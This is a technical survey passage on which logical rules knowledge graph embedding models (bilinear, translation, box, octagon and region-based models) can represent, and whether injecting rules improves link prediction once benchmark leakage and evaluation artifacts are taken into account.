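To see why, suppose the vector $\mathbf{a}$ of the first entity is fixed. Both scores are then linear in $\mathbf{b}$, so each relation holds for the vectors on one side of a flat boundary. The half-space of r can lie inside that of s only if their boundaries are parallel and they face the same way. If the boundaries are not parallel, a point can move along the boundary of r, staying inside r, until it leaves s. So for every $\mathbf{a}$, the vectors $M_r^\top\mathbf{a}$ and $M_s^\top\mathbf{a}$ must point in the same direction, unless one of them is zero. The same argument works with $\mathbf{b}$ fixed. Together, the two arguments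 show that $M_r$ and $M_s$ must be multiples of each other.

Now take the two rules that fathers are parents and mothers are parents. The matrices of fatherOf and motherOf must both be multiples of the matrix of parentOf. Suppose the multiples are 0.5 and 0.25 and all three thresholds are 1. If $s$ is the parentOf score of a pair, the model accepts

- parentOf when $s\ge 1$
- fatherOf when $0.5s\ge 1$, so $s\ge 2$
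- motherOf when $0.25s\ge 1$, so $s\ge 4$.

Every mother is therefore also a father. Other multiples and thresholds change only which of the two relations implies the other, so the model can't make them disjoint unless one is empty. Dividing each threshold by its multiple puts all relations that imply a common one into a single ranking, where each relation implies the next. This is a tighter bound than that of Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert, who conclude that there are at most two such rankings.

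The result applies to DistMult, ComplEx and matrix factorisation, where each relation accepts a half-space of pair vectors. SimplE has the same limit and a further one for chains. It can satisfy "r(X, Y) and s(Y, Z) imply t(X, Z)" only if the body can never be true or the head is always true. Otherwise, because each entity has two independent vectors, one can choose X and Z so that t(X, Z) is false, then choose one vector of Y to make r(X, Y) true and the other to make s(Y, Z) true.

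### How non-negative vectors avoid the problem

The proof assumes that entity vectors can lie anywhere, because it moves a point along a boundary without limit. Lifted injection breaks this assumption by keeping every coordinate of an entity pair's vector between 0 and 1. The region for fatherOf then has to lie inside the region for parentOf only within the cube defined by these limits, so their boundaries need not be parallel.

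Suppose fatherOf has the vector (2, −2), motherOf has (−2, 2), parentOf has (2, 2), and all thresholds are 1. A pair at (0.9, 0.1) scores 1.6 for fatherOf, −1.6 for motherOf and 2 for parentOf. For a pair at (0.1, 0.9), the first two scores are swapped. Both rules hold throughout the cube because the vector for parentOf is at least as large as the other two in each coordinate. No pair can be accepted for both fatherOf and motherOf, since their scores always sum to zero. The rules can fail outside the cube. For example, a pair at (1, −3) would score 8 for fatherOf and −4 for parentOf.

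So the geometry of lifted injection permits exclusion, although its published loss has no term that would impose it.

### Translation models: the wife who must be a husband

TransE and most of its descendants fail for a different reason. Whether they accept a fact depends only on the difference between the two entities' vectors. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert show the consequences with three rules:

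- Every wife has some husband who is married to her.
- If X is a wife and X is married to Y, then Y is a husband.
- Nobody is both a husband and a wife.

We assume that the regions for husbands and wives are convex, so each contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. On a line, if a wife is at 3 and the husband required by the opening rule is at 1, Married accepts a difference of 2. The wife is then also married to anyone at 5, who must be a husband. The husband region contains 1 and 5, so it also contains 3, which makes the wife a husband. The argument works in any number of dimensions because the wife always lies halfway between two husbands. The model can therefore satisfy the rules only if it has no wives.

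A region that depends on the sum of the two positions avoids this difficulty. Suppose husbands occupy the interval from 0 to 1.5, wives occupy the interval from 2.5 to 4, and two people are married if their positions sum to 4. Then each wife at $y$ has a possible husband at $4-y$, everyone married to a wife is a husband, and the two intervals do not overlap.

### Quasi-chained rules and convex regions

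Convex regions of any shape can represent a much larger class of rules, which Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert call quasi-chained. In a quasi-chained rule, each body atom shares at most one variable with all the atoms before it taken together. The grandparent rule qualifies because its two body atoms share only Z. Any rule with a single body atom also qualifies, and the head may contain "there exists". The constraint fatherOf(X, Y) ∧ motherOf(X, Y) → false does not qualify because its atoms share both X and Y.

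Their main positive result is that, given a set of quasi-chained rules and a finite, complete list of facts that obeys them, convex regions can represent exactly those facts while satisfying the rules for every possible vector. The construction gives each entity its own dimension, so with three people Abe is (1, 0, 0), Homer is (0, 1, 0) and Bart is (0, 0, 1). The region of each relation is the convex hull of its known pairs, meaning all weighted averages of their joined vectors. No pair of known entities is a weighted average of other pairs, so the regions add no facts about these entities.

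This works for the grandparent rule because any $\mathbf{x}\oplus\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}\oplus\mathbf{y}$ in the parentOf region are weighted averages of known parent–child pairs. Both averages must give the same weights to the entities that make up $\mathbf{z}$, so we can join the pairs that meet at each of those entities. The result is a weighted average of known grandparent pairs.

When two atoms share both variables, the weights for each entity still match but the pairs may not. Take two entities $a$ and $b$ and two relations that exclude each other:

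- sameAs($a$, $a$) and sameAs($b$, $b$)
- differentFrom($a$, $b$) and differentFrom($b$, $a$).

If $a$ is at 0 and $b$ is at 1, the sameAs pairs are the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), so their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is in the sameAs region. The differentFrom pairs, (0, 1) and (1, 0), have the same midpoint, so it is in the differentFrom region too. An entity at 0.5 would therefore be both the same as itself and different from itself. Extra dimensions don't remove the contradiction, because the two midpoints coincide wherever $a$ and $b$ are.

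The predictions for $a$ and $b$ are correct. The contradiction arises only for a new entity whose vector lies between theirs, so it matters most to systems that compute vectors for unseen entities.

One possible solution is to apply a function to each joined pair before testing whether the result lies in a convex region. Linear functions don't solve the problem. Unrestricted functions do, but they can accept only the listed facts and reject everything else, which rules out generalisation. A neural network might be a reasonable compromise, but Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert say it is far from clear how to check that such a model obeys a rule. With ordinary convex regions, this can be checked by linear programming.

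### How many dimensions rules can require

Practical models use far fewer than one dimension per entity, but some knowledge bases need nearly that many. For example, suppose there are three people and three clubs, each person belongs to all but one of the clubs, and no two people lack the same club. A rule says that nobody can belong to all three. If the people are placed on a line, one of them is between the other two. The club that the middle person lacks contains the other two people, so it must also contain the middle person because its region is convex, and this breaks the rule. In a plane, the rule can be satisfied by making the people the corners of a triangle and the clubs its sides.

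Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert extend this example to $n$ people and $n$ clubs, and prove that it needs at least $n-1$ dimensions. They use Helly's theorem: if every $m+1$ regions in a finite collection of more than $m$ convex regions in $m$ dimensions share a point, then all of them do. With their construction, $n-1$ dimensions are also enough for rules without "there exists". The example is contrived, with one rule that has as many conditions as there are people, so the bound is a worst case.

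The number of dimensions also limits which facts a model can represent. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) covers models that answer a question such as parentOf(Homer, ?) by multiplying the question's vector of $d$ numbers with each entity's vector. The table of scores for all questions then has a rank of at most $d$, however complicated the network that produces the question's vector. The paper distinguishes the number of dimensions needed to represent every graph of a given size from the number needed for one particular graph, and argues that representing every graph is unrealistic and unnecessary in practice.

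### BoxE, ExpressivE and octagons

Charpenay and Schockaert (2024) point out in *Capturing Knowledge Graphs and Rules with Octagon Embeddings* that arbitrary convex regions in high-dimensional space need exponentially many parameters. Trainable models instead build a region from many two-dimensional shapes. In the simplest arrangement, each shape constrains one coordinate of the first entity and the same coordinate of the second, and the model accepts a fact if every such pair of coordinates lies inside its shape.

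In TransE, a relation's shape is a band, which limits $y-x$ to a certain range. Bands can satisfy any chain rule, because if each step adds a bounded amount, the total is bounded too. But the order of the steps doesn't affect the sum, so the rule that the father of somebody's mother is their maternal grandfather also implies that the mother of somebody's father is their maternal grandfather.

BoxE (Abboud et al., 2020) gives each entity two vectors. A relation compares the first vector of X with the second vector of Y, and the second vector of X with the first vector of Y. This crossing lets BoxE represent facts that plain bands cannot, but it means that chain rules can hold only trivially. Following one relation from X to Y and another from Y to Z crosses twice, so the result compares the first vector of X with the first vector of Z, which no single BoxE relation does. A chain rule can still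 hold if, for instance, one of its relations is empty, but an empty relation also makes many unwanted rules true.

Charpenay and Schockaert disprove Abboud and colleagues' further claim that BoxE can represent any consistent set of rules about symmetry, asymmetry, inversion, hierarchy, intersection and exclusion. Their result covers every model built from convex two-dimensional shapes in these ways, and it again follows from Helly's theorem. Suppose that four relations can never all hold for the same pair. Then the four shapes in some coordinate have no point in common, and by the theorem neither do some three of them. Those three relations can therefore never hold together, although no rule requires this.

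ExpressivE (2023) uses parallelograms, which can represent a chain rule without side effects. Nobody has established when they can represent a whole set of chain rules. Chaining or overlapping two parallelograms may produce a shape that is not a parallelogram, so checking whether a rule holds takes a lot of computation.

Octagons avoid that computational problem. Charpenay and Schockaert limit each of $x$, $y$, $y-x$ and $x+y$ to a range, which gives a shape with up to eight sides at fixed angles. The overlap of two octagons is also an octagon, as is the result of chaining them, and simple formulas give the new limits.

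The limits on $x+y$ are essential. Without them the shape is a hexagon, and a hexagon that accepts siblingOf(Lisa, Bart) and siblingOf(Bart, Lisa) must also accept siblingOf(Lisa, Lisa), because the range of differences it accepts includes both $d$ and $-d$, and therefore 0. On WN18RR, a benchmark drawn from WordNet, hexagons ranked the right answer first for 1.8% of questions, compared with 39.6% for octagons. Hexagons failed mostly because they ranked the entity in the question first.

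Octagons can represent any set of facts, and any set of rules about symmetry, inversion, hierarchy and intersection, without adding rules of those kinds. They can also represent sets of chain rules exactly, provided that no relation occurs twice in a rule or in any rule that follows from the set. This excludes some very ordinary cases. Charpenay and Schockaert prove that octagons cannot represent the following two rules without making some other chain rule true:

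- parentOf(X, Z) ∧ parentOf(Z, Y) → grandparentOf(X, Y)
- grandparentOf(X, Z) ∧ grandparentOf(Z, Y) → greatGreatGrandparentOf(X, Y)

The guarantee also does not cover inverse relations, which useful rules often need. For example, the rule "people in the same team play the same sport" uses the relation from a player to their team, then its inverse from the team to another player. Charpenay and Schockaert suggest that octagons with BoxE's kind of crossing might handle such rules.

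How much does any of this affect ordinary link prediction? The models below learned from facts alone, without being given rules:

| Model | Chain rules it can represent | MRR, FB15k-237 | MRR, WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | yes, but in either order | 0.332 | 0.223 |
| BoxE | none | 0.337 | 0.451 |
| ExpressivE | single rules | 0.333 | 0.508 |
| Octagons | many sets of rules | 0.332 | 0.479 |

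BoxE has the best score on FB15k-237, a Freebase benchmark, although it cannot represent any useful chain. Scores on these benchmarks are evidently a poor guide to which rules a model can represent. Charpenay and Schockaert found that most of the parallelograms ExpressivE had learned were close to bands, squares or diamonds, all of which are octagons. They suspect that the small gap between ExpressivE and the octagon model comes from octagons having too many parameters rather than from their fixed angles.

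### RESHUFFLE: comparing coordinates in a different order

RESHUFFLE drops the requirement that a shape compare the same coordinate of both entities. *Differentiable Reasoning about Knowledge Graphs with Region-based Graph Neural Networks* (Pavlović, Sallinger and Schockaert, 2024) defines each relation by constraints of the form "coordinate $j$ of X is at most coordinate $i$ of Y".

Here is a small version of the uncle rule:

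- brotherOf(X, Z) requires $x_1\le z_2$.
- parentOf(Z, Y) requires $z_2\le y_3$.
- uncleOf(X, Y) requires $x_1\le y_3$.

The uncleOf constraint follows from the other two for any vectors. The reverse chain, from a parent to the child's brother, gives $x_2\le z_3$ and $z_1\le y_2$, which imply nothing about uncleOf, so the order of the relations matters, as it should.

For a whole set of rules, Pavlović and colleagues draw a graph whose nodes stand for coordinates and whose edges are labelled with relations. An edge labelled uncleOf, for example, needs a path of brotherOf and parentOf edges between the same two nodes. If they can draw a graph that contains all the required paths and doesn't imply any further rules, they can read the model's parameters from it.

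Such a graph does not always exist. Consider the rule that the children of two people in the same generation are in the same generation themselves:

$$\text{childOf}(X,Z)\wedge\text{sameGeneration}(Z,W)\wedge\text{parentOf}(W,Y)\rightarrow\text{sameGeneration}(X,Y).$$

Applied repeatedly, the rule links people by some number of steps up the family tree and the same number down. No finite graph can enforce this match when the number of steps is unlimited. The chains that lead to each conclusion must form a regular language, and these do not. The proof covers only models built from such graphs, so some other choice of ordering constraints might work.

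There are two ways to stay within the limit. A set of rules always has a graph if each rule has two conditions in a chain and the relation in the second condition is never the conclusion of any rule. For example, great-grandparents can be defined as the grandparents of a parent: grandparentOf(X, Z) ∧ parentOf(Z, Y) → greatGrandparentOf(X, Y). Pavlović and colleagues instead require only the conclusions that take at most a fixed number of inference steps, which allows any set of chain rules. Deriving a great-great-grandparent from four parentOf facts takes three steps, so RESHUFFLE can handle the two rules that octagons cannot.

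RESHUFFLE starts with a random vector for each entity and repeatedly raises the coordinates until the vectors satisfy the constraints of all known facts. Because it doesn't learn these vectors, it can process entities that were not in the training data. Random vectors can satisfy a constraint by accident, so the model may predict a few facts that don't follow from the rules, but using vectors with more coordinates can make this arbitrarily unlikely.

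However, no two relations can be made mutually exclusive. A pair of entities whose coordinates all have the same value satisfies every "at most" constraint, so the regions of any two relations overlap.

### BoxLitE: rules as exact constraints on training

Few methods in the table handle "there exists", and until recently the version with guarantees was mainly theoretical. In *BoxLitE*, Lourenço, Morgan and colleagues (2026) built a system for an ontology language with hierarchies and inverses of relations, "there exists", and exclusion between classes. The language does not allow two conditions in the body of a rule.

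BoxLitE represents each class as a box and each relation as three boxes. It uses a relation's boxes to compute a box for descriptions such as "has some husband". The rule "every wife has some husband" then means that the box for wives lies inside the box for "has some husband", which can be written as linear inequalities on the edges of the boxes. The solver must satisfy these inequalities exactly while it fits the facts, so any solution it returns obeys all the rules.

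Leaving out rules with two conditions makes the training problem convex, so that every local optimum is a global one. Lourenço and colleagues show why such rules would break convexity. An example is the rule that anyone who is male and a parent is a father. If the classes male, parent and father are represented as intervals with upper ends $m$, $p$ and $f$, the overlap of the first two ends at the smaller of $m$ and $p$, so the rule requires $\min(m,p)\le f$. The settings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both satisfy this, but their average (0.5, 0.5, 0) doesn't. The minima of a convex function always form a convex set, so although boxes can represent the rule, no convex training loss can be lowest exactly where it holds.

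The number of dimensions is again large in theory. For the rules alone, the number of classes plus three times the number of relations is enough. If the model must also represent all the facts exactly, the sufficient number grows with the number of entities. With one class, 10 relations and 1,000 people, 31 dimensions are enough for the rules alone, and 10,221 are enough for the rules and facts together.

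Lourenço and colleagues tested BoxLitE on four samples of family data, where every test fact followed from the rules and the training facts. Its MRR ranged from 0.433 to 0.720. BoxE, which had seen none of the rules, scored higher on three of the four samples, with 0.894 against 0.433 on one. The comparison is rough because the systems used different methods for choosing settings and generating false facts. Still, satisfying the rules exactly was not enough for BoxLitE to rank the facts they imply at the top.

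Mashkova and Hoehndorf point out that an embedding can reproduce everything an ontology implies and still score an impossible statement as high as one that is merely undecided. Ordinary training encourages this because random false examples include both kinds of statement, and the loss lowers the scores of both. When they used provable contradictions as the false examples, the models fit the logic better, but ranking accuracy fell.

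### When one example creates a rule

A model that can represent a rule for all entities may also learn one by accident. Kim and Kim (2026) show in *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding* that several popular models turn a pattern into a universal rule after fitting a single example exactly. In TransE, suppose that $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{r}_1=\mathbf{b}$, $\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{r}_2=\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{r}_3=\mathbf{c}$. Then $\mathbf{r}_1+\mathbf{r}_2=\mathbf{r}_3$, which does not depend on the entities, so the rule that $r_1$ followed by $r_2$ implies $r_3$ holds for all of them.

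On FB15k-237, the PairRE model nearly learned the rule that if the writer of one film acted in a second film, the second is a prequel to the first. Only a handful of examples supported this rule, but many more pairs of films met its condition.

To remedy this, Kim and Kim represent each relation mainly by a full matrix. One example then forces the chain and its conclusion to agree only for that example's starting entity. Forcing them to agree everywhere takes $d+1$ examples with independent vectors, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The measured benefit was modest. For some rare patterns, Kim and Kim divided the average distance score of the true conclusions by that of the other conclusions, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. The ratio was 0.927 for TransE and 0.869 for their model.

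With hundreds of dimensions, a sound rule with few examples wouldn't become universal either. A person who knows the rule can make up for the missing examples by requiring the product of the chain's matrices to equal the conclusion's matrix.

### Any set of facts, but not any set of rules

Researchers call a model fully expressive if, with enough dimensions, it can separate any list of true facts from any list of false ones. ComplEx and SimplE have this property, but TransE does not. Because the property concerns lists of facts, it does not by itself show that ComplEx can represent every rule.

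Full expressivity concerns only a finite list of entities, and training can place each one wherever it fits the facts. ComplEx can correctly fit every recorded father, mother and parent, and both rules will appear to hold for those people. But the model's scores for other vectors are a by-product of that fit. By the result on bilinear models, some of those vectors must violate one of the rules, unless fatherOf implies motherOf or the reverse.

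This may do little harm for a fixed set of entities, because a system could check each known pair. It matters when the model has to extend a rule to pairs it was not trained on, which is the reason for injecting rules.

A model that can represent every set of facts, and each rule on its own, may still be unable to represent the facts and a rule together. For example, convex regions can represent the four facts about sameAs and differentFrom, and they can keep two relations disjoint, but they can't do both at once.

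## Do given rules improve knowledge base completion?

A model that can represent a rule does not necessarily predict missing facts better when it is given that rule. The most detailed tests use the newspaper dataset, which combines 3,960 text patterns from *New York Times* articles with 151 Freebase relations. Only 7,293 of its 118,781 training facts belong to Freebase relations. Rocktäschel divided the entity pairs into training and test pairs and deleted every Freebase fact about the test pairs. The model then had to recover the deleted facts.

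The first experiments use 36 rules, in each of which one relation implies a Freebase relation. For example, the text pattern "#2-co-founder-of-#1" implies company/founders, and "#2-city-of-#1" implies location/containedby.

### Relations with no recorded facts

The hardest version of the test is the zero-shot case, which deletes all the Freebase training facts. The model can still learn which text patterns resemble each other, but only the rules connect the patterns to Freebase. The table gives the average precision for each relation that appears in a rule:

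| Freebase relation | No rules | Rule engine alone | Engine before training | Rule loss during training | Engine after training | Test facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| person/company | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 102 |
| location/containedby | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 72 |
| author/works_written | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 27 |
| person/nationality | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 25 |
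| parent/child | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 19 |
| person/place_of_birth | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 18 |
| person/place_of_death | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 18 |
| neighborhood/neighborhood_of | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 11 |
| person/parents | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 6 |
| company/founders | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 4 |
| film/directed_by | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 2 |
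| film/produced_by | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| **MAP** | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.34 | |
| **Weighted MAP** | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.21 | |

Rules and embeddings worked better together than separately. The rule engine alone reached a weighted MAP of 0.10 because it can apply a rule only when the exact pattern in the rule's body appears in the data. On parent/child, it scored 0.01, while the model trained with the rule loss scored 0.75 because that model could extend each rule to patterns with similar vectors.

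Most of this benefit is available without the rule loss, since letting a rule engine add facts before training already gives 0.33. The further rise to 0.38 is statistically significant, but the rise in unweighted MAP, from 0.43 to 0.52, makes it look larger than it is. Nearly two thirds of the unweighted rise comes from company/founders and person/parents, which together have ten test facts.

The test is also weak evidence about the value of independent knowledge, because Rocktäschel mined his hand-filtered rules from a model trained on the complete training data, including the 7,293 Freebase facts that this test then deletes. The Freebase facts about the test pairs were not used in this process, so no answers leaked, but the rules in effect summarise the deleted facts. Anyone could write the co-founder rule unaided, but picking out the useful patterns from 3,960 candidates is much harder,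 and here that selection relied mostly on the deleted facts.

Rocktäschel tests only whether a model can benefit from the rules, not where the rules should come from, and the result on that question is strong.

### What happens as facts are added

Rocktäschel then put back a growing share of the Freebase facts. The model with the rule loss stayed ahead of all the others until about 30% of the facts (roughly 2,200) were back. After that the gain shrank, because plain matrix factorisation could learn the same regularities from the facts. One would expect this with mined rules, since they add little to the full data. Adding inferred facts before training lost its advantage sooner, and over most of the range it did no better than using no rules.

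Rocktäschel remarks that a rule is often worth many training facts, and this curve allows a rough estimate of how many. With 15% of the Freebase facts, about 1,100, the factorisation methods reached a weighted MAP of around 0.50, compared with 0.38 for 36 rules and no facts. The 36 rules together were therefore worth fewer than 1,100 facts, or at most about 30 facts per rule.

With all the training facts, adding the rule loss raised weighted MAP from 0.64 to 0.66 and unweighted MAP from 0.66 to 0.69. But the original model of Riedel and colleagues scored 0.68 on weighted MAP without any rules. Rocktäschel attributes the gap between the two rule-free models (0.64 and 0.68) to their loss functions, since the original used a ranking loss. On weighted MAP, the choice of loss for ordinary facts mattered more than the 36 rules.

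Demeester and colleagues tested lifted injection with the same rules as the grounded method. With no Freebase facts, it reached a weighted MAP of 0.35, slightly below the grounded method's 0.38. With more than 7.5% of the Freebase facts, it scored well above both the grounded method and plain matrix factorisation. They credit this advantage to the ranking loss that lifted injection can use, and Rocktäschel also credits the non-negative pair vectors. Neither depends on the rules, and the comparison does not include the non-negative model without rules, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the rules.

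### Rules from WordNet

The WordNet test comes closer to the question of whether outside knowledge helps. Its 36 rules came from outside the data, and none of them names a relation in the test. All the Freebase training facts were available:

| Model | Weighted MAP |
|---|---|
| Original model of Riedel and colleagues | 0.67 |
| Matrix factorisation, reimplemented | 0.65 |
| With non-negative pair vectors | 0.67 |
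| With non-negative pair vectors and WordNet rules | 0.69 |

The final model scored four points higher than the reimplemented one, but two of those points came from using non-negative vectors, before any rules were added. The rules may have added less than the other two points, because the scores are rounded. Weighting each relation's published score by its number of test facts gives 0.674 without the rules and 0.686 with them, a gain of about 0.012.

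That gain is also very uneven. Of the 19 test relations, eight improved with the rules, eight got worse and three stayed the same. About four fifths of the net gain came from person/company, which has 106 of the 332 test facts and whose score rose from 0.74 to 0.77. Ten relations have four test facts or fewer. One of these, film/produced_by, fell from 1.00 to 0.33 because its only test fact dropped from first to third in the ranking.

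Demeester and colleagues hoped that a rule from "father" to "parent" would indirectly improve predictions for Freebase's parent/child relation, and there are signs that it did. The score for parent/child rose from 0.81 to 0.85, but the relation has only 19 test facts, and its score had already risen from 0.77 when the pair vectors became non-negative. Demeester and colleagues also report only one score per model, without the variation between runs. The result is suggestive, but too small to show that outside rules reliably improve predictions for relations they do not mention.

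A test with a ready-made ontology was more favourable. In *BoxE* (2020), Abboud and colleagues gave their box model the ontology's rules for SportsNELL, a sports sample of the knowledge base NELL. They report a clear improvement and also used a filtered test set designed to measure generalisation. But they warn that rules can make a poor model worse, because each false prediction can lead to more, which push correct answers down the ranking.

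### Leakage in FB15k and WN18

Much of the later work used FB15k and WN18, the samples of Freebase and WordNet on which Bordes and colleagues tested TransE. In both, many test facts restate training facts. If hasPart(car, wheel) is in the training set and partOf(wheel, car) is in the test set, a model can predict the test fact just from the two relations being inverses. This overlap, called leakage, favours rule injection because a rule about inverse relations gives the answer directly. Ding and colleagues' vector constraints and RUGE's soft labels both brought their largest gains on FB15k.

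Alam (2023), in *Rulect*, a master's thesis, measured how much of the benefit depends on leakage. Alam trained six models with and without rules that AMIE+ had mined from the training facts, using the same settings each time. He then tested the same trained models again after removing every test fact that a rule about symmetric, inverse, equivalent or implied relations could derive from a single training fact. The table gives the MRR on FB15k:

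| Model | Full test, no rules | Change with rules | Leakage-free test, no rules | Change with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 0.632 | +0.079 | 0.398 | −0.004 |
| ComplEx | 0.696 | +0.050 | 0.362 | 0.000 |
| DistMult | 0.621 | +0.030 | 0.346 | +0.001 |
| TransComplEx | 0.685 | +0.024 | 0.426 | −0.001 |
| TransE | 0.448 | +0.003 | 0.377 | −0.002 |
| LogicENN | 0.513 | −0.002 | 0.308 | +0.005 |

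The rules raised MRR by an average of 0.031 on the full test set, but the average change on the leakage-free set was almost exactly zero. The gain on FB15k therefore came from facts that a rule engine could have derived in one step.

Leakage is even more extensive in WN18. Removing it cut the MRR of RotatE without rules from 0.945 to 0.262. Injecting rules then lowered the MRR slightly further, to 0.257.

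This is a severe test because it excludes the facts that the rules imply most directly. People who use a knowledge base want those facts too, but if the rules contribute nothing else, a rule engine run alongside an ordinary embedding model would provide them without injecting rules into the embeddings. Minervini and colleagues found a similar pattern on FB122, where adversarial training with rules helped much more on facts that follow from the rules than on the others.

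The small Kinship dataset is a partial exception. Rules raised RotatE's MRR from 0.779 to 0.796 on the full test set and from 0.761 to 0.772 on the leakage-free one, so about two thirds of the gain remained. Part of ComplEx's gain also remained, but LogicENN did slightly worse with rules on both sets.

Researchers now mostly use FB15k-237 and WN18RR, versions of the two benchmarks filtered to prevent leakage. Alam found no leaked test facts to remove from FB15k-237. Rules lowered the MRR of four of the six models on that dataset, and the largest improvement was 0.002.

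Benchmark designers can also control what a test measures by generating its facts from known rules. *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2023) describes a benchmark that applies selected rules to a knowledge base and splits the facts derived from each rule between the training and test sets. Every rule therefore has training examples, and no test fact appears in the training set. Withholding those training examples would turn the same design into a test of given rules.

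### Weak baselines and tied scores

One weakness of Alam's results on FB15k-237 is that his ComplEx model scored only 0.107 without rules, while *SLogic* (Le, Son and colleagues, 2025) lists 0.24 for ComplEx. For TransE, Alam reports 0.269, Le and colleagues list 0.29, and Charpenay and Schockaert's comparison gives 0.332. Most of this spread probably comes from differences in training, and it is many times larger than any effect of rules in Alam's leakage-free tests.

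Such differences make it risky to credit rules with an improvement over another paper's baseline. A new method often comes with a better loss, more careful tuning or a restriction such as non-negative vectors, and any of these can raise the score on its own. The safest evidence comes from training one model twice and changing only the rules. Even then, rules may help a poorly trained model by supplying patterns that it would have learned from the data with better training.

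Ma and colleagues compared their method with stronger baselines, including ComplEx-N3 and RotatE. They injected rules mined by AnyBURL into ComplEx and reported improvements over plain embedding models, but called their method only competitive on WN18RR.

Ties can also distort comparisons between embeddings and systems that apply learned rules. If no rule applies to a question, every entity scores zero. Some evaluations rank the right answer just below the entities that score strictly higher, so it ranks first even though the system gave every entity the same score. With random tie-breaking, its expected rank on WN18RR, which has 40,943 entities, would be about 20,000.

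Le and colleagues re-evaluated the rule learner NCRL, giving tied candidates their expected rank. Its MRR fell from 0.67 to 0.27 on WN18RR, from 0.30 to 0.17 on FB15k-237 and from 0.38 to 0.14 on YAGO3-10, a sample of the YAGO knowledge base. Anyone relying on the original WN18RR score would have concluded that learned rules far outperform embeddings.

When ties are ranked consistently, rule learners and embedding models score similarly. Le and colleagues' own rule learner, SLogic, scored 0.49 on WN18RR, 0.30 on FB15k-237 and 0.50 on YAGO3-10, compared with 0.47, 0.32 and 0.49 for RotatE. *GLIDR* (2025) points out that even this comparison is not entirely fair, because embedding models can store information about each entity during training and use it at test time, while rules cannot.

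SLogic also shows the importance of knowing when to apply a rule. People usually live where they were born, but for the head of a large company, the company's location may be a better guide to where they live. SLogic uses the facts around the entity in the question to weight each rule. This raised MRR by 32% on WN18RR, 18% on FB15k-237 and 34% on YAGO3-10, compared with applying the same mined rules with fixed weights. Even when a person supplies a correct rule, the system must still use data to determine its weight in each case.

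### Comparing outside rules with mined rules

*RAHC* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares outside rules with mined ones in materials science. Its system treats each chemical experiment as a fact with several conditions attached, such as the solvent, temperature or reaction time, and ranks candidates for a missing condition. Some of its rules are mined from the training records, while others come from statements in scientific papers. A program extracts these statements and then searches for further evidence for and against each one.

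For each candidate, the system finds the rules that fit the known conditions and whose conclusions support that candidate. It turns these rules into a vector and adds it to the question's vector, with a learned gate that controls how much the rules count. The rules do not shape the vectors through a loss, so the results show the value of the rules' content, but not of rule injection as a method.

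Sun and colleagues removed each source of rules in turn. The task was to choose a solvent from 3,688 candidates, and these are results on the validation set:

| Rules available | MRR | HITS@1 | HITS@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.338 | 22.5% | 57.4% |
| From scientific papers | 0.349 | 24.0% | 57.7% |
| From training records | 0.373 | 26.1% | 60.2% |
| From both | 0.375 | 26.2% | 60.4% |

Outside rules helped on their own, but less than a third as much as mined rules. When the system already had the mined rules, the rules from papers added only 0.003. These rules from papers may largely repeat regularities already in the records. Similarly, Rocktäschel's rules lost their value once enough Freebase facts were available.

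Strict constraints had a different effect. The system also checks that a candidate is of the right type, that its chemical elements are consistent with the experiment, and that it does not fill two incompatible roles. It discards any candidate that fails. Sun and colleagues tested these checks on the task of finding a missing precursor, one of the starting materials for a synthesis:

| Rules available | MRR | HITS@1 | HITS@10 |
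|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.049 | 1.7% | 9.0% |
| Strict constraints only | 0.259 | 14.2% | 47.5% |
| Ranking rules only | 0.460 | 29.1% | 69.8% |
| Both | 0.461 | 29.7% | 74.9% |

A few constraints from basic chemistry raised MRR fivefold when the system had no other rules. When it already had the ranking rules, adding the constraints barely changed MRR but raised HITS@10 by five points. The constraints removed impossible candidates ranked above the right answer, but seldom moved the right answer from second place to first. This still helps a chemist who reads through a list of ten suggestions.

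*DrKGC* (2025) completes knowledge bases with a language model and uses mined rules to select the part of the knowledge base that the model is given. Removing the rules lowered MRR by 4.5% on WN18RR and 5.1% on FB15k-237, but by only 0.8% and 1.5% on two biomedical graphs.

The effect was larger in *Ontology-Enhanced Knowledge Graph Completion using Large Language Models* (2025), where the model is given a written description of the ontology's constraints and judges whether a given fact is true. The paper reports that this knowledge had an influence of between 15.8% and 20.1%. Such constraints may be especially suited to judging single facts. If the false facts are made by swapping in random entities, many will contain an entity of the wrong type, which a simple constraint can detect.

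### Graph models pretrained on other knowledge bases

Since the first rule-injection experiments, alternatives have appeared that need neither given rules nor training on the target knowledge base. The best-known, ULTRA, is a graph neural network pretrained on several knowledge bases. It builds a graph whose nodes are relations and whose links record how those relations share entities, for instance that the second entity of one relation is often the first entity of another. It computes relation vectors from this graph instead of storing one for each relation, so it can make predictions about relations and entities absent from its training data.

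ULTRA's accuracy varies widely on benchmarks that contain new entities and, in most cases, new relations. *How Expressive are Knowledge Graph Foundation Models?* (2025) lists MRRs from 0.095 to 0.785. Pretraining on several large knowledge bases may not be essential. *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (2026) trained a small graph network for 30 minutes on a single graph of 4,245 facts. Averaged over 16 training runs and 25 benchmarks, its MRR was 0.4301, compared with 0.4299 for ULTRA.

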